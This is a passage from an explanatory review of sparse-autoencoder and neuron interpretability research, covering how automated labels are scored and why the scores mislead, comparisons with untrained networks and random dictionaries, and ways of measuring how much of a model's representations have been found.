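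Real errors are less evenly spread than in the example. A scorer will rarely mistake an English recipe for Arabic script, so the label "Arabic script" may produce few false flags, while a vague label may produce many. The problem matters less to someone who already knows that the latent has fired and only wants to know what that means. It matters most when people use a label to predict when the latent will fire, which is what all three scores are meant to test.

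### High scores for inaccurate labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* shows how inaccurate high-scoring labels can be. The researchers randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose GPT-4 labels scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. The neurons fired on only 64 percent of these words and phrases. The researchers also searched a large body of text for strings on which each neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged that only 50 percent of those strings fit the label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday.

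The paper treats a label as a prediction about the neuron, so it calls the 64 percent figure precision and the 50 percent figure recall. Together they give an F1 of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's labels do contain information about their neurons. But within this high-scoring group, labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

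The paper's explanation is that random text seldom exposes a bad label, because it rarely includes passages that fit the label but don't activate the neuron. For example, a neuron that fires only on "2000" might be labeled "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI scored each label on five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If a share n of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − (1 − n)⁵, or about 5n when n is small. If one passage in a thousand contained "2001", the test would miss the mistake more than 99 percent of the time.

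The researchers also checked whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. GPT-2 XL, for example, can complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they have in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such swaps for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. Neurons chosen by their labels generally had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, except for numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations closely followed the concept had a much larger effect, so the model did have groups of neurons that mattered for these tasks, but choosing by label generally missed them.

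A scorer can even get a high score without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied 1,001 fuzzing tests of 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE latents and their labels. In 91 percent of the passages where a latent fired, its strongest activation was on the middle token, which was therefore marked. The middle token was almost never marked in passages where the latent didn't fire. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

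Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code. The rule still scored 0.880 when the marks in non-firing passages were placed at random instead. Chen found no sign that the language models used the middle-token shortcut, and did not show that the shortcut changes which latents score best. But a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can score higher. Chen recommends publishing the score of the best rule that ignores the label next to every label score.

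### Labels that change with the text

A label can describe the test passages correctly and still be wrong about the unit if the passages come from too narrow a source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this with BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They searched three collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its last layer. The sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone with only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and labelled the neuron confidently.

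Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated this for 25 random neurons and four collections of text. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of ten top sentences, compared with 14 percent of the sets of ten random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in activation space showed patterns as often as neurons did.

Their explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together and that each collection occupies its own region of the space. The top sentences in almost any direction therefore come from the same neighborhood and resemble one another, even if the model doesn't use that direction for anything in particular. So researchers should test a label on several kinds of text. Bricken and colleagues similarly ask that descriptions of SAE latents hold on diverse text, including artificial examples written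 to test them.

BERT's neurons are much less selective than SAE latents, so the illusion may be weaker for SAEs. But label scores for SAE latents are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly labelled and scored about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, changing one thing at a time, such as the text, the random draw of passages or the labeller. When only the draw of passages changed, lasting differences between latents accounted for 18 percent of the variation in detection scores in Pythia and 7 percent in Apertus. For simulation scores, they accounted for about zero.

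The ten latents with the best detection or simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores changed much less, so two teams could report similar numbers of well-labelled latents but disagree about which ones they are. Together, these pipeline choices also accounted for more of the variation than the design of the SAE did, so a difference between two papers' scores may have little to do with their SAEs.

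### Bad labels and bad latents

When a label scores badly, either the labeller missed a pattern or the latent has no clear pattern. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for telling these cases apart, which three interpretability researchers used on all 16,384 latents of a Gemma 2 9B SAE. For each latent, the researchers could see 20 passages on which it fired, labels by three language models, and three scores for each label. Each researcher spent about two hours and sorted around 90 latents into final categories by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

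| Researcher | Well explained | No coherent pattern | Label missed a pattern | Arbitrary split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 51% | 43% | 5% | 0.3% |
| P2 | 46% | 45% | 9% | 0.1% |
| P3 | 45% | 46% | 9% | 0.3% |

The pipeline labels all 16,384 latents, whether or not there is anything to describe. By these estimates, about half of them are well explained. Most of the failures come from the SAE, so better labelling alone would fix only a small share of them.

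The last column covers pairs of latents that divide a concept for no clear reason, a problem closely related to absorption. For example, one latent fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own latent.

Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the researchers with a rule based only on scores and the similarity between latents. The rule classified 58 percent of the latents with no coherent pattern as well-explained, while the researchers correctly recognized 67 to 87 percent of them.

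These figures come from 233 latents for which one author, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, decided the correct categories. On the same latents, the researchers' judgments had an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 across the categories, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The classifier made nearly all of the 16,384 judgments, so "about half" is a rough estimate, although the 233 latents were harder than average for it. Some latents in the "no coherent pattern" column may have several meanings, or be easier to describe by their effect on the output.

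### Better labellers

Much of this evidence involves older or cheaper labellers, and labellers have improved. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. It also found that scores rose when the labeller was more capable and when GPT-4 revised its labels after thinking up possible counterexamples. A year later, Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as human ones.

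More recent systems test their labels before settling on them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing labels, writes prompts to test them and revises them based on the results. Its labels were better than those written in a single attempt.

Labels can also be vague. More than 30 percent of the neuron labels GPT-4 wrote contained "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. To reduce this vagueness, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, write labels in a structured language instead of free text. These labels are as accurate as ordinary ones, and shorter and more consistent.

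Labels can also describe what a latent does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more interpretable effects on the output. The standard scores can therefore miss latents that people could understand by their effects on the output. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests labels by checking whether text written from the label activates the latent and whether a judge can use the label to recognize the latent's effect on the output.

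Recent scores are still far from perfect. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, labels by recent models averaged between 0.66 and 0.69 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5, and between 0.57 and 0.71 on simulation, depending on the text. Chen's best simulation result on ordinary web text was 0.33 for a set of GPT-2 latents, compared with 0.01 when the labels were shuffled. The same scorer got 0.48 for the same latents on Neuronpedia's stored passages. Because the test passages affect scores this much, simulation scores from different papers are hard to compare.

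Chen also repeated OpenAI's simulation test on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons with a newer scorer, a commercial model called Jev. Jev used the same passages and GPT-4's labels, and its average score was 0.197, compared with GPT-4's 0.160. A count of neurons above a fixed pass mark would probably have risen because of the better scorer, even though the neurons and labels were the same.

A better labeller also raises the count of interpretable latents. Suppose a 2023 labeller writes passing labels for 30 percent of a million latents, and a 2026 labeller does so for 50 percent. The count rises by 200,000, although the model and the SAE haven't changed. If the new labels are right, people have learned something about the model, but they haven't found any new features in it.

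## Feature counts in untrained networks and random dictionaries

Even a good label doesn't show that a latent reflects something the model learned. The third assumption behind treating a rising count as progress was that the count would be low if the network had learned nothing. Researchers can test this by running the same pipeline on an untrained network. If it yields about as many features, the original count is not, by itself, evidence of learned structure. Drug trials include placebo groups for the same reason, because some patients would recover without the drug.

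Both the model and the SAE are trained, so there are two baselines to try. One trains an SAE in the usual way on a model with random weights. The other keeps the trained model and fixes part of the SAE at random values.

### Models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried the first baseline in a paper later published as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights and in their token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. A token normally has the same embedding every time it occurs.

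| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random | Trained |
| Fully re-randomized | Random | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own values before training | Pythia's own values before training |
| Noise input | Trained | A new random vector at every position |

The re-randomized weights have the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace. For each version, Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 64 latents per dimension (about 262,000 per layer in the largest model) and 32 active on each token. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 random latents from each SAE, then scored the labels by fuzzing and detection. Each score is the probability that the scorer ranks a true example above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

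In many settings, the trained and random models had similar label scores, while the noise-input version scored at about chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activations roughly as well as the trained model's. The pattern held when training on ten times as much text and across a range of other dictionary sizes. In Pythia 1B, an SAE with only two latents per dimension reconstructed activations much worse but had similar label scores.

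For Pythia 6.9B, Heap and colleagues publish individual fuzzing scores for 16 randomly sampled latents per version, two from each of eight layers. These scores have the following averages.

| Version | Layers 0 to 12 | Layers 16 to 28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Noise input | 0.51 | 0.47 |

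Each average covers only eight latents, so small differences mean little. But the random models would clearly not have a low count of well-labelled latents, and in the later layers their count might well be higher than the trained model's.

### Why random networks produce readable latents

A network with random weights still receives real text and still represents each token with the same vector every time. The residual stream carries that vector from layer to layer. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a dictionary of 262,000 latents has roughly five per token, and an SAE can easily learn latents that fire on a single token. In a re-randomized model, one latent in layer 28 fires only on the ampersand and has a perfect score, and another in layer 24 fires on "vegetables" and scores 0.96.

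Other latents fire on several unrelated tokens. One label from a fully re-randomized model describes nouns "including core, literature, meals, and fog" and scores 0.92. Few people would call that one concept, but the automatic score doesn't penalize a label for being a list. The trained model also has such latents, at least in its first layer, where one fires on the word fragments "inst" and "intim".

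The noise-input version suggests how much depends on token identity. It has all the trained weights, but its label scores are no better than guessing once tokens lose their fixed vectors. (Trained weights can't do much with noise, so this doesn't show that they contribute nothing.)

Heap and colleagues offer two more general explanations. The first is that text is already a sparse mixture of many properties and that random weights preserve this structure. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions, written x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z contains their strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

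Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same, so an SAE can find the same sparse pattern after the multiplication as before it.

The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data, the SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct structured inputs than to reconstruct Gaussian noise equally well. The difference mostly disappeared after both kinds of input passed through a small random network, because the network's outputs were fairly sparse either way. The researchers don't say which explanation matters more for language models.

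In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings of random transformers, and the resulting models had some surprising capabilities. A random network is therefore a baseline for measuring what training adds, but we can't assume it computes nothing.

### Simple and abstract latents

Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They argue that similar average scores can hide different kinds of latents, and that those from random networks tend to be simple. To measure this, they take the passages that activate a latent most strongly and work out the share p_v of its total activation that falls on each distinct token v. Apart from scaling, the measure is the entropy of those shares:

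H = −Σ p_v log p_v

Entropy is 0 when all of a latent's activation falls on one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. Among the published latents from layers 16 to 28, entropy averaged 0.52 in the trained model and 0.07 in both re-randomized versions. One latent in layer 20 of the trained model fires on parts of surnames, such as Dunham and Jolie. Its entropy is 0.64 and its label scores 0.90. None of the 32 latents from the re-randomized models has both an entropy and a label score that high.

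This reply is good for the later layers but weaker for the earlier ones, where the trained model's latents averaged 0.14 and the re-randomized models' averaged 0.16 and 0.11.

Entropy is also only a rough measure of abstractness. In the later layers, the noise-input version averaged 0.52 as well, because a latent that fires on arbitrary tokens has activations spread as widely across tokens as one that responds to an abstract idea. High entropy therefore suggests learned structure only when the label score is high too. The measure can also be too strict, since the latent Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in mathematical prose would have near-zero entropy even though it depends on the surrounding text.

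A different measure, based on the connections between latents, separates trained from random models. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the inputs of an MLP block and another on its outputs. They calculated how much each active output latent changes when an active input latent changes slightly. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian, which has at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 nonzero entries per token in their setup. If only a few entries are large, each output latent depends on only a few input latents.

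The Jacobian had fewer large entries in trained models than in re-randomized ones. The difference was modest for ordinary SAEs and much larger for SAEs trained with a penalty on the Jacobian. Label scores were about the same with and without the penalty, so they don't reflect a property that training the model clearly affects. But the Jacobian describes how the latents in one dictionary affect those in another. It can show that a model learned something, but it can't identify which latents would have appeared without training, so it doesn't provide a count of learned features.

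### Known features and random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the SAE itself. They first made artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They gave four SAE designs 3,200 latents, matching the true number of features, and an L0 of 20.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When the features varied in frequency, as they do in real text, explained variance was about 71 percent. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other designs each recovered 7 to 9 percent (roughly 220 to 290 features), nearly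 all of them among the most common.

These features occurred independently, unlike real ones, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench*, a larger artificial dataset by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with correlated and hierarchical features. TopK again came closest to the true features, and the others did much worse despite explaining 77 to 89 percent of the variance.

For real activations, the researchers trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and held part of each SAE at random values. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. "Classification" is the accuracy of the best single latent at picking out a concept such as sentiment. "Editing" measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without changing the others.

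| SAE | What stays random | Explained variance | Classification | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions stay within a similarity of 0.8 to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Weights that determine when latents fire, except thresholds | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

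Labels for the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs on the standard measures, but it would be more accurate to say they come close. Their summary reports the best baseline for each measure, so its classification figure comes from the frozen decoder and its editing figure from the soft-frozen one. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two tasks. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence of no difference.

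The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because training can move each latent's direction as long as its similarity to the starting direction stays at or above 0.8. The new direction can be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction perpendicular to it. Training can therefore give each latent a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But this leeway doesn't fully explain the decoder's scores, since tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the classification score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

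The frozen encoder is the most relevant of the three baselines for feature counts, because the other two still learn when each latent should fire. Label scores do distinguish it from the trained SAE, since only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7. But about 99 percent of its latents were alive, so a team with a pass mark of 0.7 could still report about 22,000 interpretable features whose firing patterns came almost entirely from random weights.

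Some of those 22,000 features would still be meaningful, because Gemma had been trained and a random direction through its activations can pick up something it learned. The frozen baselines test how much an SAE's training adds, but testing the effect of the model's own training requires a randomized model. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

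### Reporting the excess over a baseline

A feature count is evidence of learned structure only if it is compared with a count from the same pipeline applied to a stated baseline. Comparing against a baseline can change the result substantially. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* studied a small network that forecasts how volatile the options market expects a stock fund to be. The usual methods found five families of concepts that reappeared across training runs. The researchers then intervened on each family's latents and compared the effects with those of intervening on matched random latents. Only one of the five families clearly passed, with effects 4.49 times the baseline.

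Agreement between training runs also needs a baseline, because large dictionaries contain some similar directions by chance. In the 100-dimensional experiment above, the closest of 3,200 random directions to any given feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.34. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited compute, the similarity between runs can remain within 1.5 percent of the value for random dictionaries even when reconstruction appears to have converged.

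The 16 Pythia latents per version show how much the test matters. The table gives the number that pass two different tests.

| Test | Trained | Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Fully re-randomized | Noise input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label score of at least 0.8 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Same, and entropy above 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By label score alone, the trained model has fewer interpretable latents than either re-randomized model, so the excess is negative. Adding the entropy condition makes the excess positive. The samples are tiny and the 0.3 cutoff is arbitrary, so this comparison illustrates the method but doesn't estimate how many features Pythia learned.

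The excess over the random-network baseline can also be too low. A trained model does represent the word "vegetables", but subtracting the baseline discounts latents for that word because a random network yields them too. The excess is a count, so it doesn't show which latents go beyond the baseline.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the baselines on the same data with the same settings, repeating the comparison with several seeds, and reporting the gap separately for each measure. A report of a feature count should give the gap as a share as well as a total. If a share p of N latents passes the test and a share q passes in the baseline, the excess is N(p − q), which grows with N even when p and q stay the same. A laboratory that announces a number of interpretable features should therefore also publish p, q, the test and the baseline.

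## Coverage, or how much of what a model represents has been found

The fourth assumption behind treating a rising count as progress was that a larger number means researchers can account for more of the model. Testing it requires knowing coverage, which is the share of the concepts a model represents for which researchers have found a unit. Twelve million latents that each matched a different concept in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer would cover 60 percent of the layer's concepts if it represented 20 million, but only 1.2 percent if it represented the billion that Amodei guessed.

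Nobody knows how many features a model represents, and Templeton and colleagues had no way to tell when they had found them all. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had taken. Researchers can instead pick a list of concepts and check how many have a matching latent, or measure how much of the activations an SAE fails to reconstruct.

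### Searching for concepts by name

Templeton and colleagues looked for particular concepts in three steps:

1. They gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token.
2. They took the five latents that fired most strongly and had Sonnet write a label for each.
3. A person read the labels and judged whether any of them singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

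The standard in the third step was fairly strict. A label like "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but it would barely pass if it said "especially" instead of "such as".

Sonnet can list all 32 London boroughs when asked, and it can name tens of streets in many of them. In the largest SAE, however, the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs and found none for the remaining 13 or so.

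This is good evidence that the largest dictionary is incomplete, but 60 percent is not an estimate of its coverage of Sonnet as a whole. Boroughs are one small category, and the researchers chose it. The test would also miss a latent that ranked sixth or had a bad label, and it would count a latent that represents only part of a concept. Sonnet may also represent some boroughs mainly in layers that the SAE didn't cover.

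### How rare a concept can be

Templeton and colleagues then asked why some concepts have a latent and others don't. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated how common each concept was by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have one was similar in all four categories, and it depended on the number of alive latents:

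threshold frequency ≈ 1 / (number of alive latents)

With 12 million alive latents, the threshold is about one mention in every 12 million tokens. The measured thresholds were consistently slightly lower, so the SAEs found slightly rarer concepts than the formula predicts. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an SAE would need about a billion alive latents, roughly 83 times as many as the largest Sonnet SAE had. If 65 percent of its latents died, as in that SAE, its dictionary size would have to be nearly 3 billion. Templeton and colleagues add that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion.

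This is the best case for counting latents, because the number of alive latents predicts how rare a concept can be and still probably have its own latent. The dictionary size would be a worse guide, since 34 million latents would suggest a threshold of one mention in 34 million tokens, which is almost three times too rare.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern is connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a population is 1/n times as frequent as the most common one. Ten times as many latents would then reach concepts that are ten times rarer. The law also makes it important to say what coverage is a share of. Suppose that a model represents a billion concepts whose frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, and that an SAE has one latent for each of the 12 million most common. It covers 1.2 percent of the concepts, but its share of all the occurrences of concepts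 in text is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12,000,000) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000,000) ≈ 16.9 / 21.3 ≈ 79%

An SAE could therefore describe most of what happens in ordinary text and still lack nearly all the concepts. The 1.2 percent matters more to someone looking for a rare concept.

The evidence for the threshold comes from concepts with an unambiguous one-word name, and even these caused some errors (a search for the element lead also finds the verb). A word search can't count examples of sarcasm, so the threshold may not hold for abstract concepts. The SAEs' training text was also very similar to Sonnet's, so it is unclear whether the threshold depends on how common a concept is in the SAEs' training data or in Sonnet's. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that SAEs recover a concept less reliably when it is rare in their own training activations.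 One SAE design can therefore look better than another just because the concepts being tested were more common in its training text.

Even where the rule holds, it applies only to concepts that have their own latent. Several latents can also express a concept together. In Templeton and colleagues' example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that an SAE needs at least as many latents as concepts if each concept must have its own. Combining latents removes that limit, and some of the missing boroughs may be in the dictionary as combinations.

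### Board games, where the facts can be listed

In a board game, researchers can list every fact about the position and check all of them. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. Their only input is lists of moves. The chess model still makes a legal move 99.8 percent of the time, and earlier research had found the state of the board in both models' activations.

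There are 12 kinds of chess piece (six in each color) and 64 squares, which gives 768 properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". Othello has 128. For each property, the researchers found the latent whose firing matched it best, as measured by F1, and averaged the results:

coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ (highest F1 of any latent for property g)

Here G is the list of properties, |G| is its length, and the sum runs over every g in G. A score of 1 means that every property has a latent that detects it perfectly. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues' slides about the work, the best latent for a white pawn on b6 scored 0.99, while the best latent for a black queen on h7 scored only 0.23.

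They also measured how well the latents reconstruct the whole board. They used 1,000 games to find latents that correctly indicated a property of the board at least 95 percent of the times they fired. On another 1,000 games, they predicted a piece on a square whenever any latent for that property fired, and compared the predicted board with the real one. The table gives the best score for each method.

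| Measure | Linear probe | SAE on the trained model | SAE on a model with random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage, chess | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Linear probes recover nearly every property from the same layer, which shows something the London test did not: the information is there, but the SAE's latents fail to isolate it. The SAEs on trained models also did far better than those on models with random weights, whereas label scores are often similar for trained and random models.

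Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because it combines information from several latents. A latent that detects a knight on f3 in only a fifth of cases has a low F1, but five such latents may together detect every case. A latent for a black queen on d5 together with a white pawn on d4 likewise helps reconstruct both squares. A low coverage score can therefore mean that an SAE has divided a property among several latents rather than missed it.

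SAEs with 8,192 latents had better coverage than those with 4,096, although the usual measures rated them about equal. But larger dictionaries are also more likely to score well on such tests by chance, because there are more latents to choose from. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled attributes of birds in photographs, and the scores of an untrained SAE rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. A comparison between two dictionary sizes therefore needs a random baseline at each size. In the same study, one of the trained designs scored best at 512 latents and got worse after that.

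High coverage doesn't require an SAE, either. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied AlphaEarth, a model that summarizes satellite data about a place as a vector. A class, such as a type of land cover, counted as covered if at least one unit could distinguish it from the others with a score of at least 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. SAEs with 1,024 latents covered between 111 and 146 of 159 classes. The vector's entries covered 151, and its principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) covered 153. With a threshold this low, one entry can cover many classes without being specific to any of them. Coverage is a poor measure of interpretability unless each unit must also match its concept closely, as in the chess test.

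Even a complete list of facts about the board may not match how the model represents it. Templeton and colleagues recall that researchers first looked in an Othello model for features such as "black has a piece here", but the model instead represented whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A test based on color would have found low coverage even in a perfect dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only positions where white was about to move. They acknowledge that their measures depend on what researchers think to list, especially for strategic ideas such as pins, and that making a comparable list for ordinary language remains a major challenge.

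### Dictionaries built for a known task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, made such a list for one narrow language task. GPT-2 Small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the parts of the model that do this and found that three attributes matter: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which name comes first.

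Makelov and colleagues used these attributes to build a "supervised" dictionary, meaning one made with knowledge of the right concepts. The direction for Mary as recipient is a difference between two averages:

u(recipient = Mary) = (average activation when Mary is the recipient) − (average activation over all prompts)

They reconstruct an activation by adding three such directions, one per attribute, to the overall average. To change the recipient from John to Mary, they subtract John's direction and add Mary's, then check whether the model predicts the same next word as when they insert the real activation from a prompt with Mary.

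The supervised dictionary did well on these tests, so it could serve as a standard for SAEs. To meet that standard, an SAE has to let researchers make the same edits by removing one latent and adding another, even if its directions are different. Among SAEs trained on prompts from this task, those of the original design did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, but two newer designs, especially TopK, were competitive with it. An SAE whose decoder stayed at its random starting values did significantly worse. SAEs of the original design trained on general web text were the least successful at editing, and their reconstructions were also poor substitutes for the real activations, which shows that a general dictionary can handle even a simple task badly.

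A thought experiment in the paper shows why the number of latents is a poor measure of coverage. An SAE with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of recipient, giver and word order. Each latent would have a clear meaning, and the SAE would reconstruct almost every prompt perfectly with a single active latent. But it would have no separate latent for Mary as recipient, so changing one name would mean replacing the whole combination. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the activation an edit replaces.

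Researchers have to find good attributes for each task before they can use this approach, and Makelov and colleagues tested it only on tasks with very regular wording. Researchers can use it to check whether a dictionary is good enough for a particular task, but adding up such results wouldn't give the dictionary's coverage of the whole model.

### What explained variance leaves out

Explained variance requires no list of concepts. It compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary around their average x̄:

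explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The Sonnet SAEs left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained. Strong and common features contribute most of the variance, so this figure doesn't measure the share of concepts that are missing. For the same reason, most of the SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data explained much of the variance but missed nearly all the rarer features.

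A single direction can distort the measure even more. Many language models have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions, often at particular tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that up to 99.9 percent of the variance in a model's middle layer can lie along one direction because of them. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

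total unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance, mostly because they reconstructed one dominant direction nearly perfectly. Only about 0.11 percent of the variance lay outside that direction, but this remainder carries most of the information about the text, and the SAEs left 33 percent of it unexplained. The problem is smaller in Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about twice the unexplained share overall. Delisle and Tan recommend removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterward. In Qwen, this reduced the error outside that direction by about a third.

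### The structure of the unexplained remainder

If the unexplained remainder consisted only of features without a latent, larger dictionaries would gradually eliminate it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this on public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* ("dark matter" is a common name for the part that SAEs leave out). They fitted the linear function of x that best predicts the error x − x̂, because such a function should be able to recover much of what is missing if an SAE lacks latents for certain directions in x.

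This function predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15 to 72 percent across SAEs. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if it contained features that larger SAEs learn. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant at a given L0. In some other layers it seemed to fall slightly, but there were too few SAEs to be sure. Larger SAEs also made their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

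To see whether the nonlinear error also contains missing features, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the other part, and its latents scored about five points lower for interpretability. These differences are modest, but both suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features. The nonlinear part still damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise.

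A better method of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues assume, but could not test, that the nonlinear part stays constant in still larger dictionaries. If it does, adding latents will never remove it, and a laboratory could keep raising its feature count while the unexplained share levels off.

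Later work partly supports this division. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text only. These left a smaller remainder on such text than Google DeepMind's general SAEs, and less of it was linearly predictable. The general SAEs had apparently missed medical features that an SAE can learn if its training text contains enough of them. A narrow SAE can therefore cover its subject better than a general one without being larger.

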